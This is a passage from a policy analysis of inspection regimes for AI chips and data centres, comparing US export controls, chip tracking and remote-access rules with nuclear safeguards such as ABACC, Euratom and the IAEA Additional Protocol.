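G42 and Core42 will lose this status in April 2027 unless they become American companies or obtain renewed approval. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how the companies could satisfy it. The political economist June Park expects Abu Dhabi to keep the status rather than restructure the companies (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026). An approval that expires is a good opportunity to require inspection, because the buyer has to return and show that it met the terms, but the published condition concerns ownership.

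The largest agreement came on 23 November 2026, when the Commerce Department (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Partnership" with Qatar. (Super intelligence is the administration's current term for AI.) The partnership covers 300,000 chips, more than eight times the 2025 limit for either of the other two Gulf states. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to QAI, a Qatari state company.

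American ownership partly substitutes for inspection, because the US government can demand records from the owner under US law without asking Qatar for a right of entry. But this would not give other governments any information.

### Renting chips across a border

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers.

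The Bureau's new rule restricts such rentals by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 Nvidia H100s.

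At full speed, 750 of these chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 15 days and the EU's 10^25 threshold in about five months. They would need more than four years to reach 10^26, which Belfield says exceeds the largest training runs of 2024. The rule therefore allows modest training but makes it hard to rent enough chips in one place to train a leading model. A company could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several data centres, as long as the data centres are not linked into a single system.

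Exporters must find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if the operator later changes how it uses them. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

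The rule also requires licences for almost all advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. US-based companies are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

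These are the broadest customer checks that any government has attached to AI chips, but they rely on documents. The rule doesn't give anyone the right to enter a data centre, and an operator can truthfully identify every customer without disclosing the size of any training run.

The legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it lobbied for a law to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that lobbying as a sign that the agency thought it needed such a law. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to provide that authority, the Remote Access Security Act. If the bill is not enacted, a company could ask a court to strike down the remote-access part of the rule.

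### Location checks and sales to China

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to stop chip smuggling. A House committee's version of March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists visits to data centres, statements by companies, and signals from the chips as options. The department would choose among them, so the law could lead to real inspection or to little more than paperwork.

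Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text provides only for "periodic" visits. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. The criticism is fair, but surprise matters less at a big site. A rack of Nvidia's current chips weighs more than a tonne, and an operator would struggle to hide thousands of them in 24 hours, the notice period under the Additional Protocol.

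The American chip industry's trade association called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they never put this in writing. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for US government audits.

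That weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least where the operator cooperates. A hostile operator is harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart explain that a chip proves its location with a secret key stored inside it, and that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace, in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), that Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants the money for defence and the Iran war. Congress had not yet voted.

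Two other measures in the package concern China directly. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or anything as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict exports of chip-making equipment and require foreign suppliers to get American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

China can get little from Nvidia even without these laws. The Trump administration had allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, one generation older than Blackwell, but Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling it in China. Chinese regulators have also discouraged purchases, so American policy is only part of the reason. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and nearby markets in the three months to October.

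### A middle-income buyer with two offers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a middle-income country wants a large data centre. American chips are worth $5 billion to it after the purchase price, and $2 billion of this comes from renting capacity to Chinese companies. Chinese chips are slower and harder to get, and are worth $1.5 billion, but their supplier does not ask for inspection. The country values avoiding the trouble, lost secrecy and political embarrassment of inspection at $1 billion.

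The buyer accepts inspection if the American offer is still the better one after subtracting these costs, as with reactors.

| American conditions | American offer ($bn) | Chinese offer ($bn) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1.5 | American chips, with inspection |
| Inspection and no Chinese customers | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 | 1.5 | American chips, with inspection |
| Inspection only, after Chinese chips improve | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2.5 | American chips, with inspection |
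| Inspection and no Chinese customers, after Chinese chips improve | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 | 2.5 | Chinese chips, without inspection |

The ban on Chinese customers is twice as great a burden on this country as inspection is. Demanding the ban uses up leverage that could have secured inspection, and it leads the country to switch suppliers sooner. A government can demand both while its chips are far ahead, but as the gap closes it may have to choose between them.

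Malaysia is the closest existing example of tying chip access to inspection. It hosts data centres that serve Chinese firms, and since November it has needed licences for most American AI chips. Its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. American pressure may well have contributed to this, though Malaysia's power supplies are strained, which gives the government its own reason to want the figures.

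The Chinese offer is also less dependable than it appears in the table. China's chip makers have struggled to supply their own market, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could break its export rules. A Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with Huawei chips that same month, but the government soon backed away from it.

Smuggling is a third source of chips. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion could have bought roughly 80,000 H100s. A government planning a showpiece data centre is unlikely to rely on smuggled chips, which come without technical support, so smuggling would barely affect the choice in the table. It matters much more for a secret cluster,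 because the people who most want to avoid inspection can pay extra to do so.

Domestic chip programmes give countries, especially China, a better alternative to American chips every year. Most other countries that design their own chips still need a foreign factory to make them, so a condition on TSMC's manufacturing could affect them where a condition on Nvidia's sales would not.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce what a supplier can ask for in return for chips. Many middle-income governments want to use AI in hospitals, schools and offices rather than train a leading model. They can download a capable model, often a Chinese one, and run it on older or slower chips. American chips are then worth less to them, so they would give up less to get them. Other governments are probably not worried about these countries' training runs. But adapting a downloaded model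 takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so inspectors who looked only for large runs would miss it.

### How long the leverage lasts

A nuclear power plant needs fresh fuel every year or two, so its supplier can regularly ask for new conditions. Tarapur's operators avoided such requests by finding other fuel suppliers. An AI chip needs no fuel, so its owner can keep using it for years without the seller's consent.

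However, chips lose value much faster than reactors. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, and by late 2026 it was selling chips two generations newer. A company that wants to compete with the leaders has to buy new chips every few years, and the supplier can set new terms each time. Buyers content with their old chips can avoid those terms by not upgrading.

This also changes how much it matters when inspectors lose track of something. Plutonium that went missing in 1990 is just as dangerous today, while a chip that went missing in 2022 matters less each year. However, a large enough stock of old chips can still train a capable model, and better training methods get more out of the same hardware.

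Al Ramiah and colleagues include a mechanism called "offline licensing", under which a chip would stop after a set amount of work unless it received a new authorisation. Chips would in effect need refuelling, and an inspectorate could withhold the authorisation from a data centre that refused a visit. If the American government alone issued the authorisations, few buyers would willingly use such chips for anything important.

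Cloud providers can already cut off customers remotely. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. This ability gives cloud providers more leverage over inspection than any other supplier, because they can suspend service the same day a customer refuses an inspection. It also gives governments that can afford their own data centres a reason to build them and rent less.

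### Export policy and a shared norm

Some of these conditions serve American policy towards China, and others could serve a rule that many countries share. One test is whether the target country could satisfy the condition by accepting inspection. Under the November rule, a Chinese company cannot gain unrestricted access to rented chips by opening its laboratories, because the restriction depends on where its headquarters are. G42 likewise can't satisfy the ownership clause by admitting inspectors. The diffusion rule partly meets this test, since companies in the middle tier of countries could obtain more chips by accepting security reviews, but China had no such option.

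Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement passes this test. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most powerful AI, and in principle any state could qualify. He would start with a chip register, then add random audits and on-chip security features, and finally connect these to the agency's inspections. He says this would take years or decades. The plan also depends on better AI continuing to require more computing power, and he accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if distributed training or more efficient methods changed that.

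The nuclear record suggests that export conditions can become a shared norm. In the 1950s the United States sold research reactors under agreements that let American officials inspect them. In 1963 the United States and Japan agreed that the IAEA would take over these inspections in Japan, and similar transfers followed in other countries. Many buyers found international inspectors easier to accept than American ones, and the United States gained a system that could also cover other sellers' customers.

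An AI version would need an agency to take over the inspections, and none exists yet. Belfield suggests building one out of the national AI safety institutes, which already cooperate on testing models. The inspections would also need a purpose that other countries share. The American inspectors of the 1950s checked that reactors were not helping to make bombs, and the IAEA could take over that job unchanged. An international agency would have much less reason to check that Chinese companies aren't renting chips in Malaysia.

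Chip counts, registers and location checks would be easier to transfer to international inspection than the rules they now help enforce. For example, both an international inspector and an American licensing officer could use a Malaysian register of imported chips. But the way a tool is introduced affects who will later accept it. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained "backdoors". China would probably accept location checks more readily if Chinese engineers had helped design them and China could see the results for American chips too.

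### Widening the American lead

Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to increase its lead over China before negotiating. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they argue that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research and more leverage in international talks. They also recommend developing verification technology and preparing for diplomacy, so they don't treat a longer lead as a substitute for an agreement.

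Scher and Thiergart also point out that if export controls keep most chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to admit inspectors. They suggest that with strict controls and well-protected models, the United States could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law for a while, without a foreign partner. This would work only until another country caught up or stole a model.

The main objection is that denying chips to a rival gives it a reason to make its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that US export controls had failed because they had spurred Chinese competitors. He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but the nuclear record partly supports his argument. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after the 1974 test and left a reactor in Rajasthan unfinished. Indian engineers completed it years late, and India then built more than a dozen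 reactors of similar design, most of them outside inspection until the 2008 exemption.

The weight this deserves depends on what China would have done without the controls. Its government had made self-sufficiency in chips a goal by 2015, years before the main American controls, and has since discouraged companies from buying chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell. The controls therefore probably pushed China to move faster on an existing programme, but they also slowed it by denying Chinese factories the best equipment. If so, the United States has gained some time, but its suppliers will have less to offer in exchange for inspection once Chinese chips are good enough.

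Restrictions on chips and cloud access also give China a reason to accept inspection only if accepting it would ease them. None of the American measures of 2026 offers China more chips, or fewer restrictions, in return for letting inspectors into its data centres. China could reasonably conclude that the restrictions would continue whatever it accepted. Iran's experience would support that view, since the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018 although the IAEA had found Iran in compliance with the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal. An exchange in small steps would be easier for China to trust. For instance, the United States could allow a fixed number of chips for each data centre that admits inspectors, with deliveries continuing only while the visits do.

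## Regional and bilateral substitutes for a worldwide inspectorate

A deal between the United States and China that traded chips for inspection visits would need inspectors, but not necessarily a worldwide agency to employ them. Two rivals can inspect each other, as Brazil and Argentina have done since the early 1990s. When other governments press the two countries to accept the Additional Protocol, they reply that their own arrangement already gives enough assurance.

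### How two rivals came to inspect each other

In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina had good reason to suspect each other. Neither had joined the NPT, and each had developed uranium enrichment in secret. Argentina announced its plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1983, and Brazil announced its navy's enrichment work in 1987. By then civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries, and the two presidents began visiting each other's plants.

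The formal steps followed quickly, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. In November 1990 Argentina and Brazil declared a common system of accounting for nuclear material, started reciprocal inspections and opened talks with the IAEA. In July 1991 they signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosives in both countries and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the inspections. That December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so both countries had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material before they joined the treaty that normally requires it.

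Inspectors from Argentina and Brazil check plants in each other's countries. They work in their own countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Each country nominates two of the four commissioners and supplies six of the twelve officers who run the agency, and the top two officers swap posts every year.

In 2024 ABACC had 100 listed inspectors and used 55 of them. They carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made another 61 visits to check the design of facilities. Brazil had only a third of the facilities but accounted for 71 per cent of the inspectors' working days, largely because the Angra 2 power station was moving spent fuel into dry storage and inspectors had to be there almost continuously from April to September. ABACC counts 119 inspections for 2025.

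The IAEA also inspects. The four-party agreement (Centre for International Law, *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil*, 1991) requires the two agencies to work together and avoid duplication, but each must reach its own conclusions from the evidence. ABACC collects the operators' accounts, sends the IAEA any changes to them every month and passes on the report of every inspection it makes under the agreement. The IAEA shares its own results with ABACC. If the IAEA found a breach, it would refer the case to the UN Security Council, according to the NTI, an American non-profit organisation.

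Everyone else learns much less. The IAEA needs a Board decision and the agreement of the countries concerned to publish even summary figures on the nuclear material. ABACC publishes totals and a general conclusion. For 2024, it reported finding no evidence that Argentina or Brazil had broken its commitments.

### Who may look for undeclared activity

The four-party agreement covers all nuclear material in both countries, but on routine inspections the IAEA can go only to strategic points agreed in advance, as in Iraq before 1991. To go anywhere else, it must request a special inspection, which both the country concerned and ABACC must agree to. If either refuses, the dispute goes to the IAEA's Board or to arbitration, though the Board can call for immediate action in an urgent case. The IAEA has slightly less freedom here than under an ordinary comprehensive agreement, because ABACC must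 also consent.

ABACC's own inspectors verify what Argentina and Brazil have declared; they do not search for undeclared activity. Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich conclude in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* that the arrangement deals with undeclared activity only indirectly, by building the two neighbours' confidence in each other.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is the older and stronger regional inspectorate. Its founding treaty took effect in 1958. Its inspectors, who work for the European Commission, check that nuclear material is not diverted from its declared use. They cover the civil nuclear industry of every EU country, including France, which has nuclear weapons. The treaty gives Euratom powers that the IAEA lacks. Inspectors have access at all times to the places, records and people that deal with nuclear material. If an operator refuses, the Commission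 can ask the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and it can punish a breach by withdrawing the operator's nuclear material.

Euratom's inspectors work from what operators declare and have no general task of searching a country for unreported plants. The IAEA does that, because every EU member without nuclear weapons has the Protocol in force, and Euratom is a party to the joint text. The IAEA and Euratom share equipment and often inspect together, but the IAEA draws its own conclusion about each country.

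Neither Euratom nor ABACC has a clear right to look for undeclared activity, but Euratom's members have also accepted the Additional Protocol, while ABACC's have not. European governments had once resisted a full IAEA role, arguing that Euratom already did the work, and the Soviet Union objected that this amounted to western Europe inspecting itself. By 1998 the same governments were willing to sign the Protocol. Since Euratom's permanent inspectorate, backed by a court, did not make the Protocol unnecessary in Europe, it is hard to see how ABACC could do so in South America.

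### Is ABACC enough?

The best argument for ABACC is that Brazil and Argentina had mostly each other to fear, so opening their plants to each other removed much of the reason to want a bomb. Their inspectors are also specialists who run similar plants at home and know where a cheat might hide something. Both countries have enriched uranium for decades, and Jonas and colleagues say nobody had raised a problem under the agreement by the time they wrote. Brazil also objects to the Protocol on principle, but those objections concern the nuclear-weapon states more than ABACC.

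Pierre Goldschmidt, who used to run the IAEA's safeguards department, argues in *NSG Should Lead By Example on Sensitive Technology Transfers* (2011) that a regional arrangement could match the Protocol only if it gave the IAEA the same access and tools. The IAEA's yearly conclusions support him. For Brazil and Argentina, as for other countries without the Protocol, the agency says only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

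The two sides are partly answering different questions, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose an outside government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a country has a hidden enrichment plant. Inspecting the declared plants, however often, leaves that figure almost unchanged. But if a year of searching under the Protocol has a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden plant where one exists, and it finds nothing, the figure falls to about 3 per cent (0.05 × 0.6, divided by 0.98).

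ABACC's defenders in effect argue that the figure for Brazil and Argentina should have been 1 per cent from the start. If they are right, these two countries are less of a worry without the Protocol than the first country is with it. But their argument rests on a judgement about history and politics, and ABACC's inspections offer no evidence that would persuade an outsider who doubts it. The same judgement would not apply to two neighbours who shared an enemy or who both wanted to hide something from the rest of the world.

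The argument is also no reason to refuse the Protocol, because searching would lower the 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. ABACC's supporters can fairly claim that the remaining benefit is small and that the governments think it isn't worth the intrusion.

### How the suppliers' rule came to mention it

The Nuclear Suppliers Group needed Argentina's and Brazil's votes for its 2011 rule on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. A November 2008 draft, which Goldschmidt quotes, would have let a buyer qualify with either the Protocol or a regional arrangement "which operates to achieve the same objective". Goldschmidt wanted the group to delete this wording because it treated the two as equivalent.

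The group met a few weeks after his article appeared, and its final text left those words out. The text accepts a regional arrangement only "pending this", meaning until the buyer has the Protocol. Jonas and colleagues took this to mean that the group thought mutual inspection gave more assurance than a comprehensive agreement alone but less than the Protocol, and that it might not trust a new arrangement elsewhere as much. Goorevich chaired the group's consultative body, so he knew the negotiations well and also had a reason to defend the result.

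According to a broader reading in the Cyber Policy Portal's database, the group acknowledged in 2011 that the four-party agreement gave guarantees equivalent to the Protocol's "in political terms". The wording of the rule supports Jonas and colleagues, but an interim concession without a deadline can have much the same effect as recognition. At the end of 2025 neither country had a Protocol in force.

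### Evidence from 33 treaties

Brazil and Argentina are one case. A wider comparison comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which in April 2026 gave about 60 professionals and students two days to work with its database of arms control agreements. One result appears in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, where Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari sorted 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, dated 1959 to 2015, by who does the inspecting: the parties themselves, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing organisation that the parties ask to inspect.

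In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Organisations supplied the inspectors for 4.9 per cent of the mechanisms in these treaties, compared with 47.4 per cent in treaties with more members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of arranging hundreds of mutual inspections, and add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. They also found that organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

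They therefore propose a new AI organisation with three layers. The first is a monitoring network that would run continuously, using data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and any readings companies volunteered. In the second, inspectors would make routine visits to the largest facilities and would also visit sites when the network detected something odd or a member asked. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger the third layer, a challenge inspection. States seldom demand such inspections, particularly when the suspected state has a powerful ally, and with an automatic trigger they would not have to accuse anyone.

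The proposal rightly removes the accusation that made the IAEA's special inspections so hard to use. But a trigger works only on data that reaches the network. A government planning a hidden data centre could withhold the grid figures, and a threshold sensitive enough to detect the centre might also trigger inspections of many innocent sites.

The percentages make the evidence for the proposal look stronger than it is. If each of the 99 mechanisms belongs to either a two-country or a larger treaty, the only whole numbers that fit the percentages are that organisations supplied the inspectors in 3 of 61 two-country mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. The tenfold difference therefore depends on three mechanisms in two-country treaties. On these counts, organisations also supplied the inspectors in fewer than half of the multilateral mechanisms, so a worldwide treaty does not need its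 own inspectorate. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for instance, members inspect each other's stations.

The 99 mechanisms come from 33 treaties, so each treaty counts about three times on average, and the choices within one treaty are not independent. The figures describe what negotiators wrote, not whether inspectors caught anybody. They also exclude treaties that failed because the parties could not agree on inspection, and an AI treaty might well be in that situation. The study is a blog post from a two-day event, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside whether the United States and China would agree to any of it.

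ABACC also does not fit neatly into their categories, because it is an organisation created by a treaty but its inspectors come from the other country. It suggests an answer to a pay problem they raise. By their figures, inspectors at the IAEA and at the agency that enforces the chemical weapons ban earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate could borrow engineers from industry for short missions, as ABACC does, instead of hiring them for a career. Secrecy makes this difficult, because an Argentine engineer who counts fuel elements in a Brazilian reactor learns little that his employer can use, whereas a Chinese engineer reading an American company's training logs might learn a great deal. Borrowed staff would be more acceptable for counting chips than for reading logs.

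### What AI bodies may inspect today

The EU's AI Office looks most like Euratom, because it belongs to a body with legal power over companies in 27 countries. But Euratom's inspectors can enter a fuel plant and measure the material there. The AI Office may examine models and documents, but it has no right to count chips in a data centre. It can act on a model that a company failed to report, as long as the model is on the European market.

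**The network of AI safety institutes** links government bodies that test advanced models. In September 2024, Belfield listed its members as the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. Its name since December 2025 has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

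The network itself has no authority to inspect, no treaty and no inspectors. Its members have used it mainly to compare methods and run joint tests. Each institute can examine only what its country's laws or its agreements with companies allow, which for the British and American institutes means models that companies choose to submit. In Belfield's five-phase plan for growing an international agency out of the network, trials of data centre audits come last, after members have run evaluations, expanded the network, agreed on safeguards and begun monitoring them.

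The network could still be useful before then. If members agreed on how to run a test, a result from Seoul could be accepted in London, and companies would face one set of tests instead of ten. But because its members are mostly allies, the network does little to reassure them about the country that worries them most, or to reassure that country about them.

A bilateral scheme between the United States and China would address that directly. The two governments have held talks on AI, but no agreement lets either inspect the other's laboratories or data centres. The closest precedent is American and Russian inspection of each other's nuclear forces.

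Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, checking what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the later START I treaty kept inspectors permanently at some factories and allowed short-notice inspections of suspect activities. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic inspections and exchanges of data, perhaps because the two countries trusted each other more and a permanent presence is expensive.

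Factory gates are also a sensible place to monitor AI chips, since inspectors can count what leaves without learning how the factory works inside. But factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that American companies design. China would want to see those counts, and Chinese officials could hardly inspect a Taiwanese factory under a treaty that treated Taiwan as part of neither side, or as part of China. Monitoring the gates of large data centres would avoid that problem, but it would miss chips that never arrive there.

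Inspection between two countries can also end because of a dispute over something else. Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. It suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired in February 2026. Brazil and Argentina are less exposed to this risk because the IAEA also inspects their nuclear plants, and both would still owe it access under the NPT if ABACC, their joint inspection agency, collapsed. An American-Chinese scheme for AI would be more likely to survive a dispute if a third party were involved, even in a small role such as keeping copies of the records.

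Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a **World AI Cooperation Organization** in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules, share technology and help developing countries use AI. The proposal gives nobody a right to inspect a model or a data centre, but the organization might someday become a place to negotiate such rights, particularly for countries that the American-led institutions leave out.

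### When a substitute is equivalent

A government that offers a regional arrangement in place of a worldwide one is asking others to rely on inspections they do not control. The regional arrangement is equivalent if outsiders can learn as much from it as they could from the worldwide one.

- **Scope.** The arrangement should cover everything the worldwide rule covers, whoever owns it. For AI this means all large clusters of chips in the territory, including government ones. ABACC does well here, with one exception. A country may use nuclear material for submarine propulsion under special procedures that keep the classified details from the IAEA. Ordinary comprehensive agreements have the same clause, but Brazil actually plans such a submarine, and IAEA chief Rafael Grossi expects ABACC's importance to grow as it does, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions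 to nuclear development*.
- **Access to undeclared sites.** Inspectors should be able to ask for a place that is not on any list, at short notice, without first having to make an accusation.
- **Independence.** The people who inspect should gain nothing by overlooking a violation. A rival's engineers pass this test as long as the two countries remain rivals. They might not if both had the same thing to hide, so an outside inspector should be present as well.
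- **Sharing of results.** Outsiders need the evidence, or at least a conclusion from somebody who has seen it. ABACC's reports all go to the IAEA. Under New START the findings stayed with the two governments.

The table applies these conditions to the arrangements that exist. The American-Chinese scheme and the Chinese organisation have no inspections to judge.

| Arrangement | Scope | Undeclared sites | Independence | Sharing |
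|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom with the IAEA and the Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ABACC with the IAEA | Yes | No | Yes, while the IAEA takes part | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Models on the EU market | No | Yes | Partly, since it must protect trade secrets |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Whatever each member can see | No | Partly, since some test their own country's companies | Methods more than findings |

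Some of the conditions matter more than others. More inspections, better inspectors or fuller reports cannot make up for the lack of a right to visit undeclared sites, because they only improve what outsiders know about declared ones. A failure to share findings is easier to fix, since the inspectors already have the evidence and only need permission to pass it on.

A regional arrangement without that right may still be worth accepting for a while. Brazil and Argentina would probably not have started with the Protocol, and in the 1990s ABACC was much better than what it replaced. Governments could recognise a regional AI scheme that inspects only declared data centres, and withdraw recognition if it doesn't add short-notice visits elsewhere by a fixed date. The suppliers' 2011 rule set no such date.

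## Holdouts who point to the obligations of the leading powers

Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol partly because of ABACC, but it also objects that the countries pressing for more inspection have kept their nuclear weapons. Egypt makes a similar objection about Israel, which never joined the NPT. Anyone who proposes AI inspection should expect the same complaint, which would be harder to answer because the United States and China have the most computing power and therefore the most to inspect.

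### The argument at its strongest

The NPT treats its members unequally. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom kept their nuclear weapons and promised in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection, and the treaty confirmed their right to civil nuclear energy.

The objectors say that the countries without weapons have kept their side of this bargain, and the IAEA's yearly findings support that for nearly all of them. The five still have almost 12,000 warheads between them, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian forces expired in February 2026. The Protocol would place new duties on the countries that did what they promised and few on the five. Refusing the Protocol is also one of the few forms of leverage the objectors have. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, but its members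 extended it indefinitely in 1995, so nobody can now threaten to let it lapse.

The American delegation gave the holdouts another argument at the 2026 review conference. According to InDepthNews (2026), it pointed out in its closing statement that the treaty is named after non-proliferation, not disarmament. But Article VI requires negotiations on disarmament, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that those negotiations must reach a result.

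But the Protocol does not mainly benefit the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If inspectors establish that Brazil has no hidden plant, its neighbours gain at least as much as Washington does, and most of them have kept their promises too. Refusal also puts little pressure on the five, which would like Brazil to accept the Protocol but would not give up their weapons in return.

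### Egypt and the state outside the treaty

Egypt set out its position at the review conference on 4 May 2026. Its delegate ran out of time, but the full argument is in Egypt's written statement. Egypt welcomed the news that Somalia, Guinea and Equatorial Guinea had concluded comprehensive safeguards agreements. By its account, every member without nuclear weapons had now met its legal duty under the treaty. Egypt argued that the next task should therefore be to bring in the countries outside the treaty, above all Israel, with all their nuclear plants under inspection.

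Egypt says that making the Protocol compulsory would burden the countries that comply and put no comparable burden on those outside the treaty. It considers this both unfair and a breach of the treaty. It also warned the IAEA against doing the same thing indirectly, by developing new inspection methods that in practice hold states to a higher standard than their agreements require.

Egypt took this position as early as the 2000s. In *Egypt refuses to sign additional UN nuclear protocols for stricter inspections*, an Associated Press report carried by Daily News Egypt, deputy foreign minister Ramzy Ezzedine Ramzy contrasts his country with Israel and refuses "any additional commitment". Egypt has since told the UN that Israel's absence from the treaty perpetuates "a dangerous imbalance in the region".

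Egypt can fairly say that it agreed to extend the treaty in exchange for something it did not receive. The 1995 conference extended the treaty without a vote partly because it also adopted a resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. No such zone exists. Many governments agree with Egypt. In September 2025 the IAEA's General Conference adopted Egypt's resolution on inspection in the Middle East with 120 votes in favour, according to Ahram Online's *IAEA General Conference adopts Egypt's resolution on nuclear safeguards in Middle East* (2025). Israel did not change its policy.

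Other countries still have a reason to want better inspection in Egypt. In 2005 the IAEA disclosed that it was investigating past Egyptian nuclear research, some of which Egypt should have reported. The agency found no aim of building weapons and no enrichment. The Protocol would help settle questions like this, especially now that Egypt is building four large reactors.

### Brazil's three reasons

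Brazil (2026) told the same committee a day later that non-proliferation cannot progress in isolation from disarmament. It described the Protocol as voluntary and said that its adoption "cannot be treated as a condition for the exercise of Treaty rights". In its national report to the 2015 review conference (United Nations, 2015), Brazil had likewise asked members to weigh any new verification duty against the five nuclear-weapon states' progress on disarmament.

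Brazil's defence ministry has been blunter. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out accepting additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress towards disarmament. A later defence document in the Cyber Policy Portal's database lists reversing the treaty's "asymmetries" among Brazil's goals.

Brazil also wants to protect its enrichment technology. In 2004 it hid the centrifuges at its new plant in Resende behind panels and would not let IAEA inspectors see them, saying it had to guard its own design. The two sides settled the dispute later that year by having inspectors check the pipes and the material going in and out. The Protocol would also cover research laboratories and the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Brazil did not mention enrichment secrets in New York in 2026, but they probably still matter to its nuclear industry and navy.

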